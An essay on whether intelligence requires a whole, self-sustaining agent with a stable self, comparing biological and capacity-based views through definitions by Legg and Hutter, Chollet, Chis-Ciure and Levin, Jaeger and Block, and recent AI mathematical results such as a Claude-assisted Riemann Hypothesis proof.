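# Whether Intelligence Requires a Complete, Self-Sustaining Agent with a Stable Self

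## The question and its terms

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what can be intelligent. Some treat intelligence as an ability that many sorts of system can have, alive or not. Others think only whole, self-sustaining beings can be intelligent, and regard anything less as an imitation. Both positions predate today's artificial intelligence (AI), but the dispute has sharpened now that some machines do hard intellectual work very well but have little else in common with living creatures.

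Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, describe how the bacterium *Escherichia coli* steers. It swims by using motors to rotate five to ten long filaments. When every motor turns counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that drives the cell forward. When one or more turn clockwise, the bundle falls apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a random new direction. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind to nutrients and toxins, and a second chemical process keeps adjusting their sensitivity to suit the concentration a moment earlier. The signal to the motors therefore tracks changes in concentration. While food is getting more plentiful, the cell tumbles less often, so it drifts towards the food. Meanwhile, it takes in matter and energy and uses them to build and repair its own parts, including the receptors and motors. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, credits well-studied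 bacteria with eight capacities of this general kind, including memory and anticipation. Still, a bacterium solves few problems, and they concern staying alive and reproducing.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that came out of his work with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and through that how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that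 Alpöge pointed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. Claude did nothing to keep itself running. It depends on people to generate its electricity and replace its broken chips, and would stop working without them.

Whether one calls the bacterium, Claude, both or neither intelligent depends a good deal on where one starts. Researchers who study cognition, a broad word for perceiving, remembering, learning and deciding, have two starting points. As Bechtel and Bich explain, using Lyon's labels, the anthropogenic approach takes human abilities as its reference, whereas the biogenic approach begins with what any organism must do to maintain and reproduce itself. The same term therefore means different things in the two approaches. Lyon defines problem solving in a human sense, as rational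 decision-making and abstract thinking, and in a biological sense, as choosing behaviour when many things vary and much is uncertain. Claude's proof fits the human sense and the bacterium's steering fits the biological one, but no experiment on either would settle which sense is right.

Asking whether a bacterium or a theorem-proving machine is *more* intelligent brings in a further assumption, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls the linear model. On this model, all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent. But the bacterium and the machine may have no common scale.

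### Two views and five proposed requirements

On the capacity view, intelligence is a property that a system can have to some degree, not a kind of being. Eric Drexler, a writer on future technology, describes intelligence in AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn't a thing* as a resource for solving problems, and a person as an entity that happens to have some. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego took a similar view in *Nature* in 2026. As Erika Johnson reports for the university, they concluded that current AI models already have general intelligence, and that it requires neither a body nor autonomy.

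On the agent view, only a being that is whole, self-maintaining or autonomous can be intelligent. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) defines intelligence biologically, as the ability to survive, and concludes that unless an AI is an artificial organism, the intelligence it displays belongs to its creators. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities about as broad as a human's.) Johannes Jaeger (2023), of the University of Vienna, draws a similar contrast based on agency. Organisms manufacture themselves, a property known as autopoiesis, and can therefore set their own goals, whereas an algorithm works towards targets that somebody else supplies.

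Whether intelligence requires a complete agent is a separate question from whether it comes in degrees, though the two disputes overlap. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) treat cognition as graded and describe a rival camp for whom it begins only at some threshold, such as a nervous system or the use of symbols. That camp fears that loose definitions will cover anything that responds to its surroundings. The graded camp fears that people will use inherited, human-centred categories to judge unfamiliar systems before testing them. But a writer who sets a high threshold, such as abstract reasoning, could still hold the capacity view, as long as anything that reasons well enough passes.

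Defenders of the agent view do not all ask for the same things. Between them, and with some help from writers who belong to neither camp, they have proposed five requirements:

- a particular material, so that living tissue, say, could be intelligent and silicon could not;
- a complete agent, which in robotics means a system that has a body, acts within an environment, runs without outside control and supplies its own needs;
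- a full range of abilities, so that brilliance at mathematics alone would fall short;
- self-sustainment with autonomy, meaning that the system keeps itself going by its own activity and has goals that originate in it;
- a stable self, a single subject, or a lasting model of one, that persists across time and situations.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. *E. coli* sustains itself about as thoroughly as anything does, but its intellectual range is tiny. Whether it has a self again depends on the definition. Lyon's biological version requires only a mechanism that distinguishes self from non-self, while the human version requires a concept of oneself. Claude has no body to maintain, yet its intellectual range is vastly wider. Someone who rejects Claude's intelligence because it is made of silicon and someone who rejects it because it has no needs reach the same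 conclusion for very different reasons.

### Three strengths of "requires"

A constitutive requirement is a feature that something must have to count as a thing of a given kind. A duet, for example, requires two performers by definition, so a soloist cannot perform one, however talented. If intelligence requires a body or a self in this way, nothing without that feature could count as intelligent.

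A causal requirement is weaker. The feature must be present for intelligence to arise or develop, but can later go away. Bread requires an oven in this sense, since it is still bread after the oven has gone cold. A practical requirement is weaker still. Intelligence is possible without the feature, but would be too slow, costly or fragile to matter, much as people could move house without a van but hardly anybody would.

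An example in AI Prospects shows why the difference matters. An adult with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories, may keep great expertise while learning nothing further. Learning was a causal requirement for that expertise, but it does not follow that an expert must still be able to learn. Drexler adds that people call children "intelligent" for learning quickly and adults "intelligent" for performing competently. The patient has lost much of the ability to learn quickly. The case shows that skilled performance can outlast the process that created it, but it does not settle which of the two meanings "intelligent" should have.

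Evidence for a weaker requirement does not establish a stronger one. Suppose every animal that can solve unfamiliar problems turns out to have a body it must feed. This could be because feeding a body is part of intelligence, because evolution had no other route to intelligence, or because bodies made the route much shorter. Or suppose robots learn some skill faster than software without a body. That supports a practical requirement, but the software that learned more slowly is no less skilled. Something outside the system may also meet a causal requirement. If human language could only have arisen among creatures with bodies, a machine that learns from their writings may inherit the benefit without having a body itself.

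A constitutive claim looks easier to refute because a single case of intelligence without the feature would be enough, but both sides have to agree on the case. Claude's proof will not persuade Bruiger, who can credit the intelligence in it to the people who built and used the machine. Citing the proof assumes what is in dispute, as does defining intelligence to exclude machines. The most useful cases are those both sides accept beforehand, such as a human patient who has lost one of the five features and kept the others.

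Claims of different strength often appear in the same text. Bruiger suggests that some kind of selection, comparable to natural selection, may be the only way for an AI to become autonomous and general. This is a tentative causal claim, and engineers could in principle prove it wrong. The statement that a tool has only its maker's intelligence is constitutive, and no engineering result bears on it directly.

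In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, Will Conner objected to Chen and colleagues that a condition can be necessary without being constitutive. Anything coloured must take up space, for instance, but taking up space is not part of what colour is. Conner thinks the serious case for agency and autonomy is that they are necessary for intelligence in this way. The distinction makes little difference to weighing evidence, because a claim that nothing could be intelligent without autonomy rules out as much as a constitutive claim does, and the same counterexamples would refute it. Conner's other objection, that an argument about *general* intelligence may not apply to intelligence as such, or vice versa, matters more in practice.

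### Intelligence, consciousness and moral status

Intelligence concerns what a system can work out or achieve, while consciousness concerns whether it experiences anything. The usual formula, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that a system is conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that system. Sentience is narrower and means experience that feels good or bad. Moral status is a separate question of whether a being's interests count for their own sake when others decide what to do.

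Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, hold that consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle. They add that the features that indicate consciousness, according to theories of it, overlap closely with those that general intelligence needs, so the two might increase together in practice, though they concede that this part of their work is speculative and contested. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives a simpler argument for independence, which is that a program that solves calculus problems can outperform most people, yet few would suppose that it feels anything. This argument persuades only those who already accept that the program is intelligent, and many people would not call a calculator intelligent. Better evidence that the separation is fair to both sides is that Bruiger, who holds the agent view and ties intelligence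 to survival, also thinks a definition of intelligence need not mention experience.

Writers conflate intelligence with conscious experience, partly because people have both. Desmond and Haslam observe in *What is intelligent life?* that when we see a sea otter use a tool, we may assume it can also count, plan ahead and recognise itself in a mirror, because a human tool user can. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. In Lyon's table, "awareness" in the biological sense means turning towards a stimulus and attending to it, while in the human sense it includes what it is like to be someone. The philosopher Ned Block's term "access consciousness" refers to information being available for reasoning and the control of action, which is close to a description of intelligence and does not imply experience.

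Work on bacteria provides a clear example of moving from a claim about cognition to one about consciousness. Arthur Reber and colleagues argued that all living things are conscious, starting from the premise that single cells show clearly cognitive behaviour. *Cell consciousness* objects that even if some of this behaviour is cognitive, it is no evidence of consciousness. The argument that a machine does not really reason because it feels nothing moves in the other direction. It needs a further premise, that intelligence requires consciousness, and that premise needs its own defence. Any argument that draws a conclusion about intelligence from the claim that only living matter can be conscious needs the same premise.

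Moral concerns can also affect whether people call a machine intelligent. *Just aware enough* (2026) notes that people who attribute consciousness to an AI system may trust it more and may grant it moral status. Chandaria and colleagues describe the harm that mistakes in either direction could do. We could divert resources and rights to things that feel nothing, or fail to recognise suffering on a huge scale. Someone who fears the first outcome may be reluctant to call a machine intelligent at all. But intelligence and moral status are separate questions, since a machine could prove theorems without having interests, and a creature that can suffer has a moral claim on us even if it is bad at mathematics.

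### Language models and AI agents

Claude is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the training process. The network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. In pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the predictions are wrong. The network comes to represent whatever patterns improve its predictions, without anyone writing in rules of grammar or facts about chemistry. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using worked examples, people's judgments of which answers are better, and automatic checks in fields with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

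Using the finished model is called inference. The model takes in text and produces a continuation piece by piece. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The weights normally stay fixed throughout. AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World* calls this a frozen model, one that performs without modifying itself. Operators can run many identical copies of such a model at once.

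An AI agent is a model inside a loop. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model responds with a next step, such as a web search or a change to a file. Surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding, carries out the step and returns the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Scaffolding can also store notes, so the agent has access to earlier work even though the model's weights have not changed.

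"Agent" here means much less than it does in "complete agent" or "agent view", and "autonomy" also varies in meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as acting autonomously, meaning that they work without close supervision. Jaeger contrasts organisms with algorithms on the grounds that organisms originate their own goals. Bechtel and Bich call organisms autonomous because they produce and maintain themselves through their own activity. An AI agent that works unsupervised for a week on a goal its user typed in is therefore highly autonomous in the engineering sense, but not at all in the biological sense that applies to *E. coli*.

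## Definitions of intelligence and what each one requires

Psychologists had written dozens of definitions of intelligence before anyone needed one for machines, and a few of them mention life. W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as the ability of an organism to solve new problems. A. Anastasi defined it as the combination of abilities that a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture. Others, such as L. M. Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", don't mention life. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects such definitions and looks for what they have in common. Nearly all concern an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most also imply that the individual has a goal, since success and failure depend on one, and that it does not fully know its surroundings in advance. The paper concludes that an agent is intelligent to the extent that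 it can reach its goals in many different environments.

Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out the organism in Bingham's and the survival in Anastasi's. They remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They also describe a game in which the more intelligent player can be the one who dies. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, and anyone who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds a sensible player says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player who had not spotted the pattern might say no and live. Someone who equates intelligence with the ability to survive, as Bruiger does, can fairly reply that an ability shows up over many situations, not in one freak case. But this reply makes the survival definition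 look like a special case of Legg and Hutter's, with staying alive as the goal.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter then turned their sentence into a formula. They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going, and the agent sends back an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar when it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

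The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment, $\mu$ (mu), is a similar rule for observations and rewards. $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. $\sum$ adds up the results for every environment in $E$, and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the total.

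The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Some weighting is needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter based this one on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows the principle will do well in simple environments, which count most.

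Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits, and an agent scored 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. The weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so the agent's universal intelligence is 0.125 + 0.03125 = 0.15625. An agent that scored 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second would get 0.265625, because the simpler environment counts eight times as much. Specialists therefore do badly. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score and rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

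The formula depends on the agent only through its policy, $\pi$. Legg and Hutter say that $\pi$ could be an algorithm or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. A brain, a computer and an ant colony would have the same score if, after every history, they took each action with the same probability.

Still, the formula presupposes two things that a defender of the agent view might cite. The system has to interact with something, so a proof on paper has no score. It also has to receive rewards from the environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that in people the reward is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. But an agent with full control over its own reward could award itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between agent and environment, but they fold it into the environment for convenience.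 An animal's hunger could therefore count as part of the "environment", and the formula does not specify whether a goal originated inside the creature or was set by a programmer.

The exact score is also impossible to compute, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that this makes it difficult to turn the definition into a practical test. The complexities also depend on the computer assumed to run the programs, so a different choice can change which of two agents ranks higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection matters because the scores depend heavily on the weights, and the two agents would tie if the two toy environments counted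 equally.

### Efficiency in learning

A high score can come from ability, from long practice or from knowledge that a designer put in beforehand. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would tell these apart. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the test departs from the training. In symbols,

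$$I=\underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left(\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right)$$

$T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the measurer places on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the system could not have got from its starting state and the simplest rule that worked in training. $P$ is the system's priors, the share of the solution it had at the start, and $E$ is the relevant new information it received during training. The formula averages the result over all the tasks.

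Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.3. Both began with priors of 0.1, but one needed experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 1 for the first system and 0.5 for the second. By this measure, the first is twice as intelligent on that task, although a test of skill alone could not distinguish them.

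Legg and Hutter considered adding efficiency to their definition but decided against it. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But this example is about efficient use of physical resources, while Chollet is concerned with efficient use of information. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours agents that learn quickly from data. The two definitions differ more over priors and scope. Chollet penalises priors, and Legg and Hutter do not. Chollet also thinks a useful measure has to start from tasks that matter to humans, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted one that favoured no species.

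Under Chollet's definition, intelligence must involve learning, which many tests of performance do not require. He separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. If an algorithm trains a network to play a game, the algorithm is the intelligent system, and the finished network has skill but no intelligence. A language model's weights normally stay fixed in use, but the definition does not necessarily exclude it, because it can still work out an unfamiliar puzzle from a few examples in its input. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, attributes the first real signs of this ability to models that reason before answering. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on those tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, a difference that accuracy scores do not show. The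 survey compared costs, so it does not directly measure the information in Chollet's formula.

Chollet assumes the system is trying to become skilled and explicitly declines to model why. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accordingly says his definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. It also warns that tests built on the definition may measure skill at one kind of puzzle.

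*ARC-AGI-3* goes some way towards adding goals. It places the player in an unfamiliar turn-based game on a coloured grid, with no instructions or stated objective, and compares the number of moves it needs with the number that people need. The player has to work out what counts as winning, which the foundation calls goal-setting. However, the designers fixed the winning condition in advance. Discovering someone else's unstated goal is an intellectual feat, and may well be what an employer wants from an assistant, but it is different from having a goal of one's own.

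### Searching better than chance

Chollet and Legg and Hutter had machines in mind. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, begin with living things, including ones without brains. They take up the psychologist William James's idea of intelligence as reaching the same goal by different means, and treat an organism as searching through a space of possibilities. To describe the space, one lists the states the organism can be in, the moves between them, the moves that are physically impossible, a way of ranking states, and how far ahead the organism can look. Its search efficiency is then

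$$K=\log_{10}\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}\right)$$

where $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the average cost of reaching the goal by a random walk and $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the organism's own average cost. (This $K$ has nothing to do with Kolmogorov complexity.) A system that does no better than chance has a $K$ of 0, and each additional unit means a tenfold saving.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first case is the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which crawls towards a chemical signal. Its goal is about ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres, away. From measurements of how these cells move without a signal, they estimate that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A cell following the signal takes about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster than the random walk and gives a $K$ of 2.18 to 2.30. Another common formula for random walks would halve the random-walk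 estimate and lower $K$ to between 1.88 and 2.00, so the result does not depend much on the choice of formula.

The second case is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow its head. Emmons-Bell and colleagues put worms in barium chloride, which destroyed the heads of about 83% of them within 72 hours. By day 37 the worms had grown new heads that tolerated the chemical. The activity of about 2,700 genes differed between the new heads and the old ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires the right change in ten of these genes. There are about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about $6 \times 10^{27}$ seconds to try them all. The worms took $3.2 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, which gives a $K$ of about 21, meaning they were about $10^{21}$ times faster than chance.

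Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, but it depends almost entirely on the number ten, which they assumed and did not measure. If two genes were enough, there would be about 3.6 million combinations, and the same stem cells could try them all in roughly 45 days. The worm's 37 days would then be barely better than chance, with a $K$ of about 0.1. The baseline also assumes that a blind search must try every combination, but if many combinations worked, it would probably find one much sooner. The worm's recovery is remarkable, but the figure of 21 depends more on the assumptions about random search than on what the worm does. Chis-Ciure and Levin themselves stress that $K$ is only as good as its baseline.

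Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the ranking of states as reflecting an organism's own goals or its conditions for staying alive, but calculating their measure, $K$, requires neither. An observer picks the goal states, so one could also calculate $K$ for a route-planning program, or for a marble in a bowl, which reaches the bottom much faster than a random walk would. Their verbal definition excludes the marble because it requires success despite unforeseen obstacles, and a marble cannot go around a barrier. To exclude the marble numerically as well, one would have to include such obstacles in the problem.

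### Two lists that build in more

Jaeger, in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, thinks that definitions based on problem solving are too narrow for what people ordinarily mean by general intelligence. He adopts a minimum list of seven characteristics from the computer scientist Herbert Roitblat:

- reasoning
- problem solving
- learning
- using common-sense knowledge
- defining and adjusting one's own goals
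- dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations
- creating new representations of what one knows.

Jaeger thinks only the first three can be formalized, and learning only in part, so algorithms cannot achieve the rest. He ties the fifth to life because he holds that only self-producing systems can originate goals. But his list conflates whether people can define an ability precisely with whether a machine can acquire it. For example, nobody has written a complete definition of English grammar, yet language models learned it from examples.

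Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define intelligence by four characteristics: motivation, the ability to predict signals, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They class emotion, consciousness and the creation of new goals as human properties that intelligence does not need. In their view, an uncaring program that only followed instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. "Motivation" therefore means less here than it usually does. In their main example, a person sets the goals for a language model that works on the internet, and the model needs only some way of telling better states from worse ones.

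The lists also differ in whether they give necessary or sufficient conditions. Jaeger's seven are all necessary, so a system that lacks any one of them does not qualify as intelligent. Ma and Narayanan say that anything with all four of their characteristics is intelligent, but something with only three could still be intelligent too. They use the list to argue that intelligence needs no body, and they acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

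| Definition | A body? | Survival? | Goals of its own? | A self? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No | No | No: reward comes from outside | No |
| Chollet | No | No | No: the motive is left open | No |
| Chis-Ciure and Levin | No | No, though it can serve as the goal | No: an observer can pick the goal | No |
| Jaeger | Not on the list | Not on the list | Yes | Not on the list |
| Ma and Narayanan | No | No | No: a person can supply them | No |

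Even the most demanding definition here includes only one of the four features. Jaeger brings in bodies and survival through a further argument about where goals come from, and the list could still be right if that argument were wrong.

### Block's lookup table

If intelligence is purely a matter of performance, then anything that performs well enough is intelligent, however it does so. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, set out to refute this with an imaginary machine. His target was a refined version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. On the refined version, a system has conversational intelligence if it is capable of responding sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. (Block means "intelligent" in the sense of having thought or reason at all, and not in the sense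 of being cleverer than someone else.)

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who record every one in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps choosing the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores these conversations. When a judge types a first sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth from one of them, and so on until the hour is up. Its replies are always sensible, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them.

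Legg and Hutter accept the consequence that Block finds absurd, that a machine able to succeed across a huge range of environments is intelligent whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Other defenders of behavioural tests dispute Block's example. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows it to be unintelligent. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues that no machine that merely memorised its answers could pass Turing's test.

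For real machines, the size of the table supports the second reply. If the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of 20 turns, the table would need to cover $10^{60}$ conversations, and the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. Any machine people could build would have to work out most of its answers, so good conversation can be strong evidence of intelligence. But Block was asking what intelligence is, and a machine that is impossible to build can still be a counterexample to a definition.

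He claims that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Suppose someone plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does well against both. His play seems intelligent until we learn that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. Most people would then stop calling it intelligent, without feeling that they had changed the meaning of the word. The table would similarly score close to zero on Chollet's formula, because a system that has the answers before it starts has nothing left to generalise.

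Block says his argument does not count against machines in general. If engineers gave a machine ways of learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is not our parents'. This bears on Bruiger's claim that a non-living AI displays only the intelligence of its makers. International Business Times reported that some of the advances in Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis went beyond Alpöge's own command of the mathematics, so we cannot trace every step to a person the way we can trace a joke in the lookup table to the programmer who thought of it.

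Block thinks a system needs a certain richness of information processing to be intelligent, perhaps including general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he cannot say exactly how much processing is enough. It need not resemble human processing, and he says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because their minds worked differently. Being alive would not supply what the table lacks. Block points out that a person with a photographic memory could memorise the replies of a team of brilliant philosophers and recite them in the right places. The brilliance would still be the philosophers', even though the person reciting the replies is alive, has a body and presumably has a stable self.

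### Verbal and real disagreements

Chollet says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that he means his to be useful, not the one true definition. Jaeger complains that debates about general intelligence often reflect differences in definition. Some of the disagreement between the capacity view and the agent view may therefore be about what the word means. To check, both sides could stop using the word and state what they expect a particular system to be able to do. If their expectations match, they disagree only about whether to call the system intelligent.

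One reason to prefer a definition can be that it explains or predicts something its rivals miss. Chis-Ciure and Levin propose this test for applying terms such as "cognition" to cells, and say the terms should be judged by how well they help with prediction, control and discovery. Their two worked examples do not yet show that their own measure, $K$, predicts anything new about amoebas or worms. Chollet's definition makes the clearer prediction that, of two systems with the same score, the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge should do better on the next unfamiliar task. Block's requirement also makes a practical difference, because a lookup table small enough to build would fail once the conversation went beyond its stored replies, while a system that worked out its answers might continue.

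The same test applies to Jaeger's list. If only systems with their own goals can handle ambiguous and ill-defined problems, then an AI that pursues other people's goals should keep failing at them, however much its developers improve it. Repeated failure would be evidence that having its own goals helps make a system intelligent. If the AI succeeded, Jaeger could still keep self-chosen goals on the list, but he would need a reason other than that they help solve problems.

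## The argument that intelligence is a capacity, not a being

People usually talk about intelligence as something a person has, like strength or patience. Writers on AI, though, often speak of "an intelligence" or "the AI", as if the word named a kind of creature. Drexler, in the AI Prospects essay that calls intelligence a resource, blames this on the habit of picturing machines as people. His reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

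1. The word "intelligence" covers two abilities, learning and doing.
2. The two can come apart, so that something has one without the other.
3. AI developers normally keep them apart, by training a model first and putting it to work afterwards.
4. Developers can copy models, combine them and have them delegate tasks to one another.
5. So what exists is a pool of resources for solving problems, and not a single intelligent entity.

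People use "intelligence" for both learning and doing, although Chollet would reserve it for learning. Chen and colleagues put more weight on doing. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they point out that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as a master who took one year. Elisa Freschi replied on the same site that children learn language from vastly less material than language models do, and that the easiest explanation is that children recognise patterns while models rely on quantity. She may be right about how each learns, but the chess master who learned more slowly still plays equally well.

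The amnesic expert shows that learning and doing can be separated, but the premise that AI developers separate them needs more qualification. In November 2026 an internal research version of Claude was working on the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), it read a construction from a recent OpenAI result on November 5, and by November 14 it had a proof that drew on it. In the everyday sense, Claude learned something on the job, even if its weights stayed fixed. Developers keep *lasting* changes to a model separate from its use, but the model can still learn in other ways while it is being used. They could also abandon this practice at any time. That would not weaken Drexler's argument much, because one capable system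 with fixed weights is enough to show that capable systems need not modify themselves.

His examples of the pool are dated. They include systems that design proteins and two mathematical systems from the winter of 2023–24, AlphaGeometry and FunSearch. Developers have since put more abilities into single general-purpose models, so the pool now holds fewer and broader items than he described. Developers still copy those models freely and run them in teams.

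The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion. When a publisher prints a million copies of a novel, each copy is still an individual book. Similarly, when a developer runs a million copies of a model, there may be no intelligent entity, or there may be a million. Drexler allows in a footnote that powerful AI agents are possible, and says only that other ways of organising the work are equally capable. His premises therefore support only the claim that a high level of intelligence does not have to take the form of one lasting being.

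Even this assumes that the pool is a pool of *intelligence*. Drexler says that the combined abilities of AI systems amount to what he would call intelligence, but Bruiger could accept all four premises and answer that they amount to a large set of useful tools. The essay explains how machines could be intelligent without a central being, but it gives little reason to think that they are intelligent.

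### What the capacity belongs to

A capacity has to belong to something. Solubility, for example, exists only as a property of sugar, salt and other soluble things. If intelligence is a capacity, some system must have it, and a defender of the agent view can then ask whether that system is a being. Drexler concedes that intelligence must belong to a system, since he calls it "a property of intelligent systems".

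The best reply is that the owner of a capacity can be temporary, or spread over several parts. A jury can weigh evidence and reach a verdict, though it is formed for one trial and disbands afterwards. Similarly, Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function in two sessions of Claude Code, the company's software for running Claude as an agent. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down, and credited "a group of agents" (El Mostrador, *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos*, 2026).

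Whatever has the capacity can also include a person. thezvi's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a simplified setting, and steered the project towards a realistic setting that resembled it. Claude then, he says, "began to leave me in awe" with dozens of suggestions, one of which fixed the length of a chain of operations at the heart of the argument. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared them to a skilled jockey on a fast horse. Nobody knows whether Claude would have succeeded with a different collaborator, so the safest claim is that the pair had the ability for as long as they worked together.

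A collection can apparently be intelligent only if its parts can use each other's results. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) reports that on November 23, 2026, both companies published proofs of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 claim about the limits of efficient calculation, and that their systems had worked out the proofs independently. It would be odd to credit the proofs to a single system made up of both companies' models, because neither had access to what the other found. This partly supports the agent view, since it means that intelligence requires an organised system rather than a heap of components. But a jury meets the condition even though it has no metabolism and disbands after the trial.

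### The argument from how we judge people

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks try to establish what Drexler assumes. According to Johnson, they begin with four things that general intelligence does not require: perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields; mastery of everything, which no person has; working the way a human brain does; and exceeding human ability. They also say it requires neither a body (citing the physicist Stephen Hawking) nor autonomy.

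That leaves breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them, not just getting by. The four authors offer no exact threshold. They think clear cases are enough, such as people, who qualify, and pocket calculators, which don't.

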